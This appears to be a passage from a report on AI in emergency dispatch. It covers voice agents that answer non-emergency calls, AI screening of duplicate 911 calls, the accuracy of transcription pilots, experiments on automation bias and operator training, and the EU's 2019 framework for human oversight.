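Some triggers for a transfer are simple. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, AVA transfers callers who say "fire" or "smoke", and also reacts to background noises that suggest an emergency, according to TMJ4. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, it transfers a call if it can't identify what the caller needs, according to Gov1's *Mich. communications center introduces AI ‘dispatcher’ to answer some calls*. Other transfers depend on the conversation. In Volusia County, Florida, a caller reported a crash without injuries, but AVA transferred the call to a 911 dispatcher after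 a passenger mentioned chest pains, according to ClickOrlando (2025).

Callers can also ask for a person in Brown County, Wisconsin, according to WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). At the Willamette Valley centre in Oregon, a caller who says "dispatcher" three times gets one, according to Norcross's interview in *Have a non-emergency?* (2026), but a frightened caller who doesn't know this rule may not repeat the word that often.

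It is less clear whether a dispatcher can watch one of AVA's calls and break in. WTAQ and CRESA's *Meet AVA*, an explanation from the emergency centre in Clark County, Washington, describe only transfers. A monitoring screen would be possible, but AVA is meant to free dispatchers for 911 calls, and a dispatcher who spent the shift watching the screen could not take them.

Neither source describes what happens if AVA goes down, but dispatchers would presumably have to take its calls. In a test on six non-emergency lines at Willamette Valley, AVA handled 60.7% of calls, so an outage would give dispatchers about two and a half times as many calls on those lines as they take when AVA is working.

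### New Orleans: screening duplicate 911 calls

A single car crash in New Orleans brings 20 or more 911 calls, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. The city's 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), has used AI on some of them since autumn 2023. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Someone has already reported a crash, and responders know about it.
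2. Every call-taker is busy when another 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash.
3. The software names the location and asks whether the caller is calling about that accident.
4. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.
5. If the answer is yes, the software explains that 911 knows about the crash. It asks callers who were involved or know something more to stay on the line, and tells the others that they may hang up.

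The software can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, according to Fox News. No operator can step into the AI's conversation, because all of them are on other calls. As a safeguard, the call goes to a person if the software can't understand it or if there is silence, confusion or an unexpected answer. Staff can ring back people who hang up while waiting for a person.

That also answers one public objection. People in danger sometimes pretend to order food so that an attacker in the room won't realise they have called 911. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes a commenter who wondered what would happen if AI answered such a call. In New Orleans, a request for a pizza wouldn't count as a yes, so the caller would go back to the queue.

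The weak point is that a caller may say yes about the wrong crash. If another car runs into the stopped traffic 150 metres behind the first collision, a driver who sees only the second crash may assume 911 is asking about that one, say yes and hang up.

OPCD reviewed every call that the software handled in its first three months and found no errors. Carbyne, which makes the software, has reported about 3,500 screened events in a 90-day period. If OPCD reviewed a similar number of calls, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200, or 12 calls a year. (When a check of *n* calls finds no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) If a caller never described a second crash, reviewers could have recognised it only by comparing the call with later reports from the same street.

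### Emergencies that software closes as routine

OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, told Axios that an AI mistake on a non-emergency line is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas on 911 "someone could die" (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026). That is true of most calls, but people don't always choose the right number, and the call involving the passenger with chest pains began as routine.

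If AVA had missed the chest pains, no dispatcher would have had a chance to override it. The caller could still have hung up and dialled 911, as Waukesha's greeting tells people with an emergency to do. But this protects only callers who know they have an emergency. A man who rings to say his elderly neighbour hasn't collected her post for three days may be satisfied when AVA takes a report and says someone will look at it.

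Successes are also much easier to notice than failures. Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* describes a power cut during which about 600 people called a non-emergency line in two hours. The AI connected one caller, who depended on a medical device that had stopped working, to a 911 operator. Aurelian's chief executive, Max Keenan, could recount this case because the transfer made an operator aware of it. A missed emergency would look like a successful routine call in the records.

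Some centres have people review the calls afterwards. In Volusia County, staff read AVA's record of a call in full and note the caller's concerns, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*. In Snohomish County, Washington, a reporter described a car in a fire lane to AVA, which said a dispatcher would review the call, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Reading the record can catch an emergency that AVA recorded correctly but misjudged. If AVA misheard the caller, the reviewer would have to listen to the audio to find the error.

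In Arlington County, Virginia, calls that the AI handles successfully end without reaching a call-taker, according to *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. Callers there can opt out at several points and join the non-emergency queue. A centre with this arrangement would have to look for its mistakes deliberately, and it could do so in a few ways:

- Staff could listen to a random sample of recordings, but it would have to be large. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the calls that AVA closed was an emergency. That would be 35 in 35,000 calls, yet a sample of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing none of them. Staff would need about 3,000 recordings for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours of listening.
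- Software could search for 911 calls from the same number or address in the hours after AVA closed a call. This is cheap and covers every call, but it misses people who never rang again.
- Staff could ring back callers who hung up partway through or asked for a person and didn't get one. If they do this within minutes, they may still be able to send help in time.

A fair assessment would also count the emergencies that people miss while callers are on hold. Willamette Valley had kept non-emergency callers waiting for up to 25 minutes. Government Technology reports that Fasold calls the 911 queue in New Orleans "blind" because call-takers can't tell which waiting call is the most serious. An AI agent that answers at once and asks a couple of questions might find more emergencies than it overlooks. This seems quite likely where queues are long, but a centre can't know without measuring both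 the emergencies the agent finds and those it overlooks.

### Sumter County: a person on the line and software taking notes

In Sumter County, a person answers 911 calls. The county handles about 80,000 calls a year. Motorola software transcribes and summarises every 911 call, and dispatchers can share the information with responders almost immediately. Stephen Kennedy, the county's 911 coordinator, told the Independent Tribune that the software also flags words such as "shooting" and "cardiac arrest", so a dispatcher can send help while the call-taker is still asking questions.

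If this software stops working, the call-taker can still talk to the caller and type notes by hand. A plausible but wrong transcript is more dangerous than an outage because the call-taker has no obvious reason to distrust it.

Keyword flags can highlight minor calls and miss serious ones. A woman who says her husband had a heart attack last year has used a flagged phrase, though he may only have a sprained ankle today, while a caller who says "he's gone grey and I can't wake him" has used none. A busy dispatcher who has come to depend on the flags might take the second call less seriously.

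In a Motorola press release on Business Wire, Kennedy said that staff "don't have to lose time checking the details". On Motorola's blog, Nogueira (2025) quotes an official in Highlands County, Florida, saying that dispatchers like being able to copy the AI's summary and paste it into the dispatch system. Both sources are marketing, and staff may check more carefully than they suggest. But a call-taker who types a summary has to decide what mattered in the call. Pasting the AI's summary removes that step, and the ambulance crew, which hasn't heard the caller, receives the software's version.

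### Missing words and invented sentences

The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) ran pilots of transcription and translation software in 2024. Gizikis and Lonergan (2024), in *AI Special Project Final Report*, describe very uneven results:

| Where | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | About 70 test calls in several languages | Transcripts very good in Spanish and Portuguese, good in English and French, very poor in Czech |
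| Basque Country | 25 simulated calls in Spanish | Mostly faithful, with large gaps in hands-free calls from vehicles |
| Trento, Italy | About 2,500 emergency calls | Call-takers rated the software poorly |
| Sweden | 40 recorded calls in Swedish | Not precise enough for emergencies |
| Ludwigshafen, Germany | 600 emergency calls and 80 test calls in other languages | Staff were "highly satisfied" and the centre kept the software |

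Missing words in transcripts were the most predictable problem. The software in Trento had to process calls with screaming, weak phone signals and people talking over each other. Noise filters can help, but call-takers in Portugal preferred to switch theirs on by hand because background noise can be informative.

The Czech transcripts also sometimes contained sentences that nobody had spoken, particularly when people talked fast. Some had sentences in the wrong order. The software couldn't recognise questions that differ from statements only in intonation, so a call-taker's "He's breathing?" could appear as "He's breathing."

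The software in the Basque pilot recognised vehicle makes and number plates well, but was only moderately good with medicines, diseases and road names. It often got the names of people and organisations wrong. Even one error in a 200-word transcript can make it useless if the error is in the street name.

Calls in a second language cause further problems. The company behind the Czech and Spanish pilots reported difficulties when callers mispronounced words or switched languages during a call. In Andalusia, translations were too literal, and background noise delayed them too much for a fluid conversation. The Ludwigshafen software sometimes confused Spanish with Portuguese until the company let call-takers lock the language. But before the pilot, the centre had relied on the languages its call-takers happened to speak, so even imperfect translation was a large improvement.

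Speech recognition has improved since 2024, so these results probably understate the accuracy of current software, especially in English. OPCD trained its system on local 911 recordings to better recognise New Orleans accents and street names. But callers still scream and phones still lose signal. Summarising also adds another step at which software can leave out a detail or the word "not".

### How a call-taker can check a summary

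The quickest check is to read the important facts back to the caller: "You're at 14 Oak Street, he's awake, but he can't lift his arm. Is that right?" This takes a few seconds and can correct mistakes by the software, the call-taker and sometimes the caller. The address should come first, followed by whether the patient is awake and breathing and whether anyone has a weapon.

Comparing a summary with the transcript only shows whether the software summarised the transcript accurately. If the transcript has the wrong street, the summary will have it too. Replaying the audio can settle what the caller said, and a dispatcher who didn't take the call may have no other way to find out. But replaying takes longer than checking the transcript, and if the caller is still on the line, the call-taker can ask them instead.

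CRESA explains that when the voice agent AVA transfers a call, the information it has gathered is passed on too, so the caller doesn't have to repeat everything. That saves time, but a call-taker who doesn't hear the caller repeat the address may not notice that AVA got it wrong. The call-taker could confirm two or three facts and skip the rest.

Reading back doesn't work as well through a translation tool, because the same tool translates the question and the answer. Asking in different words may expose a mistake, but a human interpreter would be better if one is available quickly. Motorola puts an emblem on information that comes from AI so that operators can verify it, according to Computer Weekly. Operators still have to know, for example, that street names deserve more suspicion than number plates.

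### What EENA and NENA advise

EENA's report recommends that centres test software on realistic emergency calls before connecting it to their dispatch systems, and that call-takers take part in pilots and give regular feedback. It also suggests longer trials. This advice is sensible, particularly for languages that a company hasn't concentrated on. A US centre could, for example, test Haitian Creole or Vietnamese separately instead of relying on a product's list of 45 languages.

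The report also warns that experts may need to train language models before the models give call-takers medical or safety advice. In a simulation with 184 people, a tool that suggested questions averaged 4.1 out of five stars, yet the Ludwigshafen centre concluded that it wasn't ready and needed much more medical knowledge. Staff can like a tool that gives poor advice, so a centre shouldn't treat a satisfaction survey as a test of accuracy.

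April Heinze, a vice president at the 911 association NENA, told the Independent Tribune that people reporting an emergency to 911 should hear a reassuring human voice. She said a possible exception was large events such as wildfires, when AI could ask whether callers are reporting the known fire, have useful information or have a different emergency. Asking directly about a different emergency might also catch some of the second crashes that a yes-or-no question would miss.

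In Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls*, NENA's technology chief, Brandon Abley, worries that AI is spreading faster than people can learn its dangers. He wants standards and procedures for new kinds of calls, such as automatic alerts from smartwatches. A policy analyst in the same article argues that people should verify AI outputs or make the final decision. Staff can practically do this for a transcript, but not for 35,000 calls that centres gave to a voice agent because nobody was free to take them.

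EENA's recommendations don't cover outages. A centre could switch its AI off for a quiet hour every month, which would let staff practise working without it and let supervisors see how quickly the queue grows. It should also have a plan for an outage during a storm, when calls surge and staff are most likely to need the software.

### Short-staffed centres and wary staff

The main argument for these tools is that centres can't find enough staff. A 2023 study by the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch found a vacancy rate of 25% in US dispatch centres, according to the Independent Tribune. Keenan says 80% of new dispatchers quit within two years. Aurelian estimates that 64% of calls to dispatch centres aren't emergencies and that AI can handle 70% of those, which would be about 45% of all calls. The company has an interest in the estimate, but Willamette Valley's 60.7% isn't far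 below its 70%.

In Brown County, AVA costs $110,000 a year, and a state grant covered 90% of that. The centre took about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, so the full price is less than 70 cents per call. In New Orleans, where the agency is about 40% short of staff, Fasold estimates that the crash screening saves call-takers at least two hours a day. At the volume Carbyne reported, two hours would be three minutes per screened call, which seems high for a duplicate report, but even one hour would help a centre with callers waiting.

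Many dispatchers worry first about losing their jobs. Volusia County's sheriff told staff that AVA "isn't here to take your job", and his office, which employs them, reports that morale has risen since it began using AVA. Some staff in Ludwigshafen also feared that AI would replace them, but the centre reported that this fear faded once they had worked with the software.

In Seattle, labour leaders have raised concerns about the nurse line that the fire department's AI suggests for some patients. A contractor runs the line, and the city's response-time standards don't apply to those calls, according to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*. A dispatcher can reject the AI's suggestion, but can't control how long a patient referred to the line waits for the contractor.

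Voice agents could also make a dispatcher's day harder, because a shift without minor calls consists entirely of emergencies. New staff also lose the easy calls on which they could learn. Keenan argues, perhaps rightly, that switching between calls about barking dogs and calls about shootings exhausts people, so removing the minor calls may also relieve some strain. Brown County has promised that AVA won't affect staffing levels. A county that leaves posts empty because the software is handling the calls will have fewer people to answer the phones when the software stops working.

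## Experiments on training operators to doubt a system at the right time

Training can prepare operators for AI errors by explaining how a system works, telling them where it fails, letting them experience a failure, or keeping up the skills they need to work without it. Researchers have hardly tested any of these methods in dispatch centres, so nobody knows which ones a centre should prioritise. None of the dispatch studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed was an experiment on operator training. The best evidence comes from students running a simulated spacecraft, and most of the rest comes from doctors and online volunteers.

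### Letting trainees experience a failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students in Berlin supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks, so checking took time they needed for other work, as it would in a dispatch centre.

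All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly during practice. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how well they had done at detecting faults. The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, three of which the aid got wrong:

| Error by the aid during the test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had also met missed alarms |
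|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% failed to catch the fault in time | 18% failed |
| Second missed alarm | 22% failed | 18% failed |
| False diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

Experiencing missed alarms in training greatly reduced errors of omission, but only for the first missed alarm in the test. By the second, the students in the other group had learned the same lesson from the test itself. This kind of training therefore helps by teaching people the lesson earlier, before a patient depends on it.

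The training did not reduce errors of commission. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the readings more often while no alarm was showing (19 clicks a minute compared with 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, trainees experienced false diagnoses and afterwards checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

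If dispatchers learn the same way, practising with missed cardiac arrests won't make them more suspicious of the address in an AI summary. A course would have to include each kind of error that matters. But the experiment had only about a dozen students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect on false diagnoses.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment, *Misuse of automation* (2010), with 88 students who had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. An automated aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all the students a false diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had previously seen only correct ones. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13.

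The effect of meeting an early failure may have faded quickly. Some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final false one, and others saw twenty. After five, 6 of the 22 students who had not met an early failure followed the false diagnosis, and none of those who had met one did. After twenty, which took about two hours, 3 of 22 students without an early failure followed it, compared with 2 of 22 with one. These numbers are too small to establish that the protection wore off, and the students who had met an early failure were still checking slightly more of the relevant readings (97% against 92%). But a dispatcher may go weeks between noticeable failures, and neither experiment tested how much of the effect would remain after that long.

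Five of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. Similarly, even if a centre requires a check, a call-taker can read the address back to the caller without listening to the answer.

Manzey's 2010 review with Raja Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. This is hard to reconcile with the Berlin results unless "prevented" means eliminated. Cutting the share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5% would be worthwhile if the effect lasted.

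### Explaining the system and warning about its errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

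The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The recommendations were flawed in three of the six cases, so if the whole difference came from those three, scores on them were about 28 points lower. This average includes physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

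Physicians in the trial could still be misled after 20 hours of AI training, even though they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, whereas a dispatcher often has about one. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it and an untrained group might have done worse.

A follow-up study had more encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an on-screen prompt. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again wrong in three of six cases, either alone or with the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. They produced the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who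 saw the benchmark accuracy and the rating scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Several differences might explain why this colour code worked when the Swedish dispatchers had ignored a similar one. The physicians also saw a number, and they had time to read the rating. The rating also added new evidence, since three other models had assessed the answer, whereas the Swedish colours showed only the model's confidence in its own ranking. The trial tested everything together, so it can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that the physicians became better at spotting errors themselves, because they may simply have used the rating to decide which answers to distrust.

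How a trainer phrases a warning also seems to matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 people to classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. Other researchers have found no difference between these two phrasings, so the effect may be fragile, but using the first one takes a trainer no extra work.

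In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors also helped. In a third, with 243 people, those who had read the warning still made more errors with the AI's support than people who worked without AI. Unlike dispatch calls, the images were easy to classify unaided, so the same warning could have a different net effect in a centre where the software catches cases that people miss.

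Professional experience only partly protects people from relying on wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. A new tool could easily build the same trust by accident during its first weeks in a dispatch centre.

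In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta, and 79% agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. Lack of training was among the barriers to adoption, but a lecture on the dangers of overreliance would probably tell these clinicians little they don't already believe.

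Almost all of these experiments used written cases or still images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from September 2026, comes closer to an emergency call because physicians received suggestions while still talking to the patient. It too found signs of overreliance.

### Keeping the skill to work without the system

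Operators can lose skill quickly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that did different amounts of the work in the spacecraft simulation. People who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they went back to managing faults by hand. This happened within an experiment, so it probably reflects lost practice or attention rather than the slow decline over several years that should worry a centre. How fast a call-taker's skill would decline is unknown.

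People can also pick up the software's mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants classified 60 images with a biased AI and then 25 on their own. People who have worked with such a system tend to repeat its errors after it is gone, though warnings reduced this tendency. Suppose a triage tool consistently underrates confused elderly patients. Dispatchers who have used it for a year might underrate them too, and switching the tool off would not restore their earlier judgement. A drill without the software should therefore test whether operators repeat its typical errors, as well as how fast they work.

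### Making people decide before they see the advice

A centre can also change the procedure so that operators have to form their own judgement. Psychologists call such procedures *cognitive forcing*. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports the best-known test, in which 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

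| Share of meals | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: participant picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The procedures reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy, because participants who had to think for themselves rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so these figures imply that participants' accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

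With a more accurate system, the gain from rejecting more wrong answers would not offset the loss from rejecting more right ones. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people reacted in the same way, a forcing procedure would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The procedure makes more sense when the tool is often wrong, or when following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

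The forcing procedures were slower and less convenient for participants, who rated the systems that used them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not as harder to use for the task itself. Participants who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so popularity with staff is a poor guide to whether a procedure works. A 30-second wait is too long for many emergency calls.

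Forcing procedures don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. In that experiment, three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Asking for a judgement first could make underreliance worse, because people may defend an answer they have already given. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then see an AI's advice and decide again. Dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384), while those who were right switched to its wrong answer in 14% (82 of 569). The advice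 therefore produced a net gain of 57 correct answers in about 5,350 decisions, or roughly 1%.

No group in that study saw the advice immediately, so the order may not explain the result. Still, the result is a reason for caution in a centre like Copenhagen's, where dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. Making them commit to "not an arrest" before showing the alert seems unlikely to help. The procedure would fit better where patients are already waiting in a queue, as in the Swedish trial. A dispatcher could take a few seconds to note which of two patients seems sicker before revealing the score.

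### When an explanation helps

Explanations can increase or reduce people's trust in wrong advice, depending largely on how hard the explanations are to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and check when it takes little effort compared with the alternatives. In five experiments with 731 people, as *AI Watchdog* summarises them, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

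*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this account. In one experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. In tasks like these, a full explanation lets people see directly whether the answer is right. A dispatcher could check a highlighted phrase from the call almost as easily by asking the caller about it, but a paragraph on how the model weighed twelve risk factors would offer nothing comparable to check. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, as one would expect if it averaged over explanations that are easy to check and ones that are not.

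Sometimes the safest change is to have the system give information without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send police or medical help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. This was a web experiment, but its task is closer to a dispatcher's than any other in this section, and the change required no training. The drawback is that people who can ignore a biased flag may also ignore a correct one.

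### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare two similar systems that the US Army and Navy trained their crews to treat very differently. The Army's Patriot missiles and the Navy's Aegis ships can both identify aircraft, pick out threats and fire without a human decision, although a person can stop them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Critics said that the crews' training consisted of "rote drills" rather than practice in judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of these involved coalition aircraft that had been wrongly classified, and three people died. In some of the incidents the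 system was not in automatic mode, and the crew confirmed the mistaken engagement although they had the power to override it.

The Navy relied more on people. Several trained sailors help identify each aircraft and can do it by hand even when the Aegis combat system is running automatically. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

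The evidence is too thin to conclude that the Army trained its crews to trust too much and the Navy trained its crews to trust too little. It comes from a few disasters fifteen years apart, in different kinds of combat, and an official review of the Patriot incidents also blamed the displays, software and protocols. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on faulty equipment dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier.

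That manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working, but it also instructed them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they had no correct response. Sailors who followed it would doubt the equipment and fire anyway. Dispatch training could have a similar gap if it teaches dispatchers to doubt an AI output but not what to do next, such as asking again how the patient is breathing and sending help if the answer is still unclear.

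### A training plan for a dispatch centre

Consider a centre with 60 operators whose software flags suspected cardiac arrests and summarises calls. In the European Union, training may also be a legal duty, but the plan below is about what would work. Much of it is inference:

| Part of the plan | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Local error rates | Tested with online volunteers, with mixed results for the exact wording |
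| Seeded wrong outputs | Tested with engineering students, over a few hours |
| Drills with the system switched off | Inferred from control-room simulations |
| Feedback on outcomes | Inferred, though the missed-alarm training included feedback on performance |
| Retraining after each update | Inferred from accidents with cars and weapons |

The centre has to measure the software's local error rates itself. None of the 11 model-development studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed had tested its model on independent data from elsewhere, so a figure from another city may not apply. If about a fifth of alerts are correct, following up 250 of them would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. At Copenhagen's call volume, this would take less than a month. Estimating how many cardiac arrests the software misses requires about 200 confirmed arrests, which would take about three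 months at the same volume.

Trainers should then give both figures as errors, saying that "four in five alerts are false" and that the software "misses about one arrest in seven". They should add the same figures for the operators, if the centre has them. An operator who hears only about the software's mistakes might reasonably decide to ignore it, even if it catches arrests that people miss.

**Seeded wrong outputs.** Each operator takes twelve simulated calls in a two-hour session. The software's output is right in most of them, but the session includes a cardiac arrest with no alert, a false alert, and a summary with the wrong house number. It should also include a correct alert that looks wrong, such as one for a patient whose wife insists he is breathing. Copenhagen's dispatchers already saw plenty of false alerts at work, so they would have had more to learn from the few correct ones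 they were inclined to dismiss.

After each simulated call, the trainer asks what the operator saw and heard that supported the decision. This should reveal who checked only superficially. The trainer also explains that some kinds of error are more common in the session than in real work, so that operators don't leave too suspicious of the system. The wrong outputs must stay in the simulation, because planting one in a live call could delay help.

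Software can play some of the callers. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates calls covering 32 types of complaint and six types of caller, including people who speak limited English. Four physicians rated 100 of its calls highly, but AI played both dispatcher and caller in them, so the ratings don't measure whether people learn from such calls. An earlier tool, Sim911, trains human dispatchers with an AI caller.

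Four sessions a year would take 480 hours of operators' time in total, or about a quarter of one full-time job, plus the trainers' time. The three-month interval is a guess, because the Berlin experiments tested people within hours.

Operators take a third of the simulated calls with the AI switched off. The trainer compares these decisions with those they made with the software running, and looks for mistakes that the software tends to make. A live drill during a quiet hour would test the centre's procedures, but too few serious calls would come in to test the operators' judgement.

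Operators need to learn which alerts were right, but their own cases won't give them enough examples. At the rate of correct alerts in Copenhagen, a dispatcher would wait more than two months for one. The centre could circulate ten anonymised cases a month from all staff. These should include both successful and unsuccessful overrides.

Supervisors would also have to change what they hold operators accountable for. Operators have a reason to check the software if their centre judges them by whether they used the evidence available during the call. The Oslo dispatchers, by contrast, had a reason to follow their cards. This too is an inference, since none of the trials described here varied what operators were accountable for.

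**Retraining after each update.** Before a new version goes live, the centre runs the same few hundred recorded calls through the old and new versions. It uses the calls where the output changed as examples in the next training session. Kahn and colleagues recommend requalifying users where the technology warrants it, and note that carmakers often change a car's driver-assistance software with only written notes.

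An update can also make software better than operators remember. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, trust recovered slowly after one early failure and never reached the level of students who had not seen one. Operators who have learned to dismiss mediocre alerts may keep dismissing them after they become much better, so the training session after an improvement should include several correct alerts that the old version would have missed.

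The centre could draw lots to decide which operators train first, so that it can test the plan while introducing it. *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response*, a simulation trial from August 2026, randomised 50 dispatch staff in Bangkok, all of whom completed the trial. It tested an app rather than AI training, but it shows that busy centres can take part in randomised experiments.

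Sixty operators are too few if each sees only one wrong output, because detecting a fall from 20% to 5% in the share who follow it would take about 70 people in each group. The trial becomes feasible if each operator sees about six wrong outputs, or if several centres take part. The test should include an equal number of correct outputs that look doubtful, because otherwise a course that taught operators to reject everything would get a perfect score.

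## The 2019 EU ethics guidelines: what human oversight asks of a dispatch centre

A trained operator still needs a way to stop the software, enough time to do so, and a plan for what happens to the callers afterwards. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, were an early attempt in the European Union to set out what human oversight involves. They are voluntary and cover all kinds of AI, so a dispatch centre has to work out how they apply to emergency calls.

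The independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) wrote the guidelines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the group in 2018. The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft, according to the Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines set out seven requirements, which the group considered equally important. Human agency and oversight is listed first. The others are technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

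The guidelines included a trial list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems. After a pilot in the second half of 2019, the AI HLEG published a revised version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). The group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The expert group distinguishes three forms of oversight:

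- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation.
- *Human-in-command* means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decide when and how to use it. That person may decide not to use it in some situations, or make sure that someone can override it.

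The cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen and the Swedish risk score both had a human in the loop, because a dispatcher made every decision. When the voice agent AVA finishes a call by itself, a person can at best be on the loop. Chicago exercised human command when it decided to drop its gunshot sensors.

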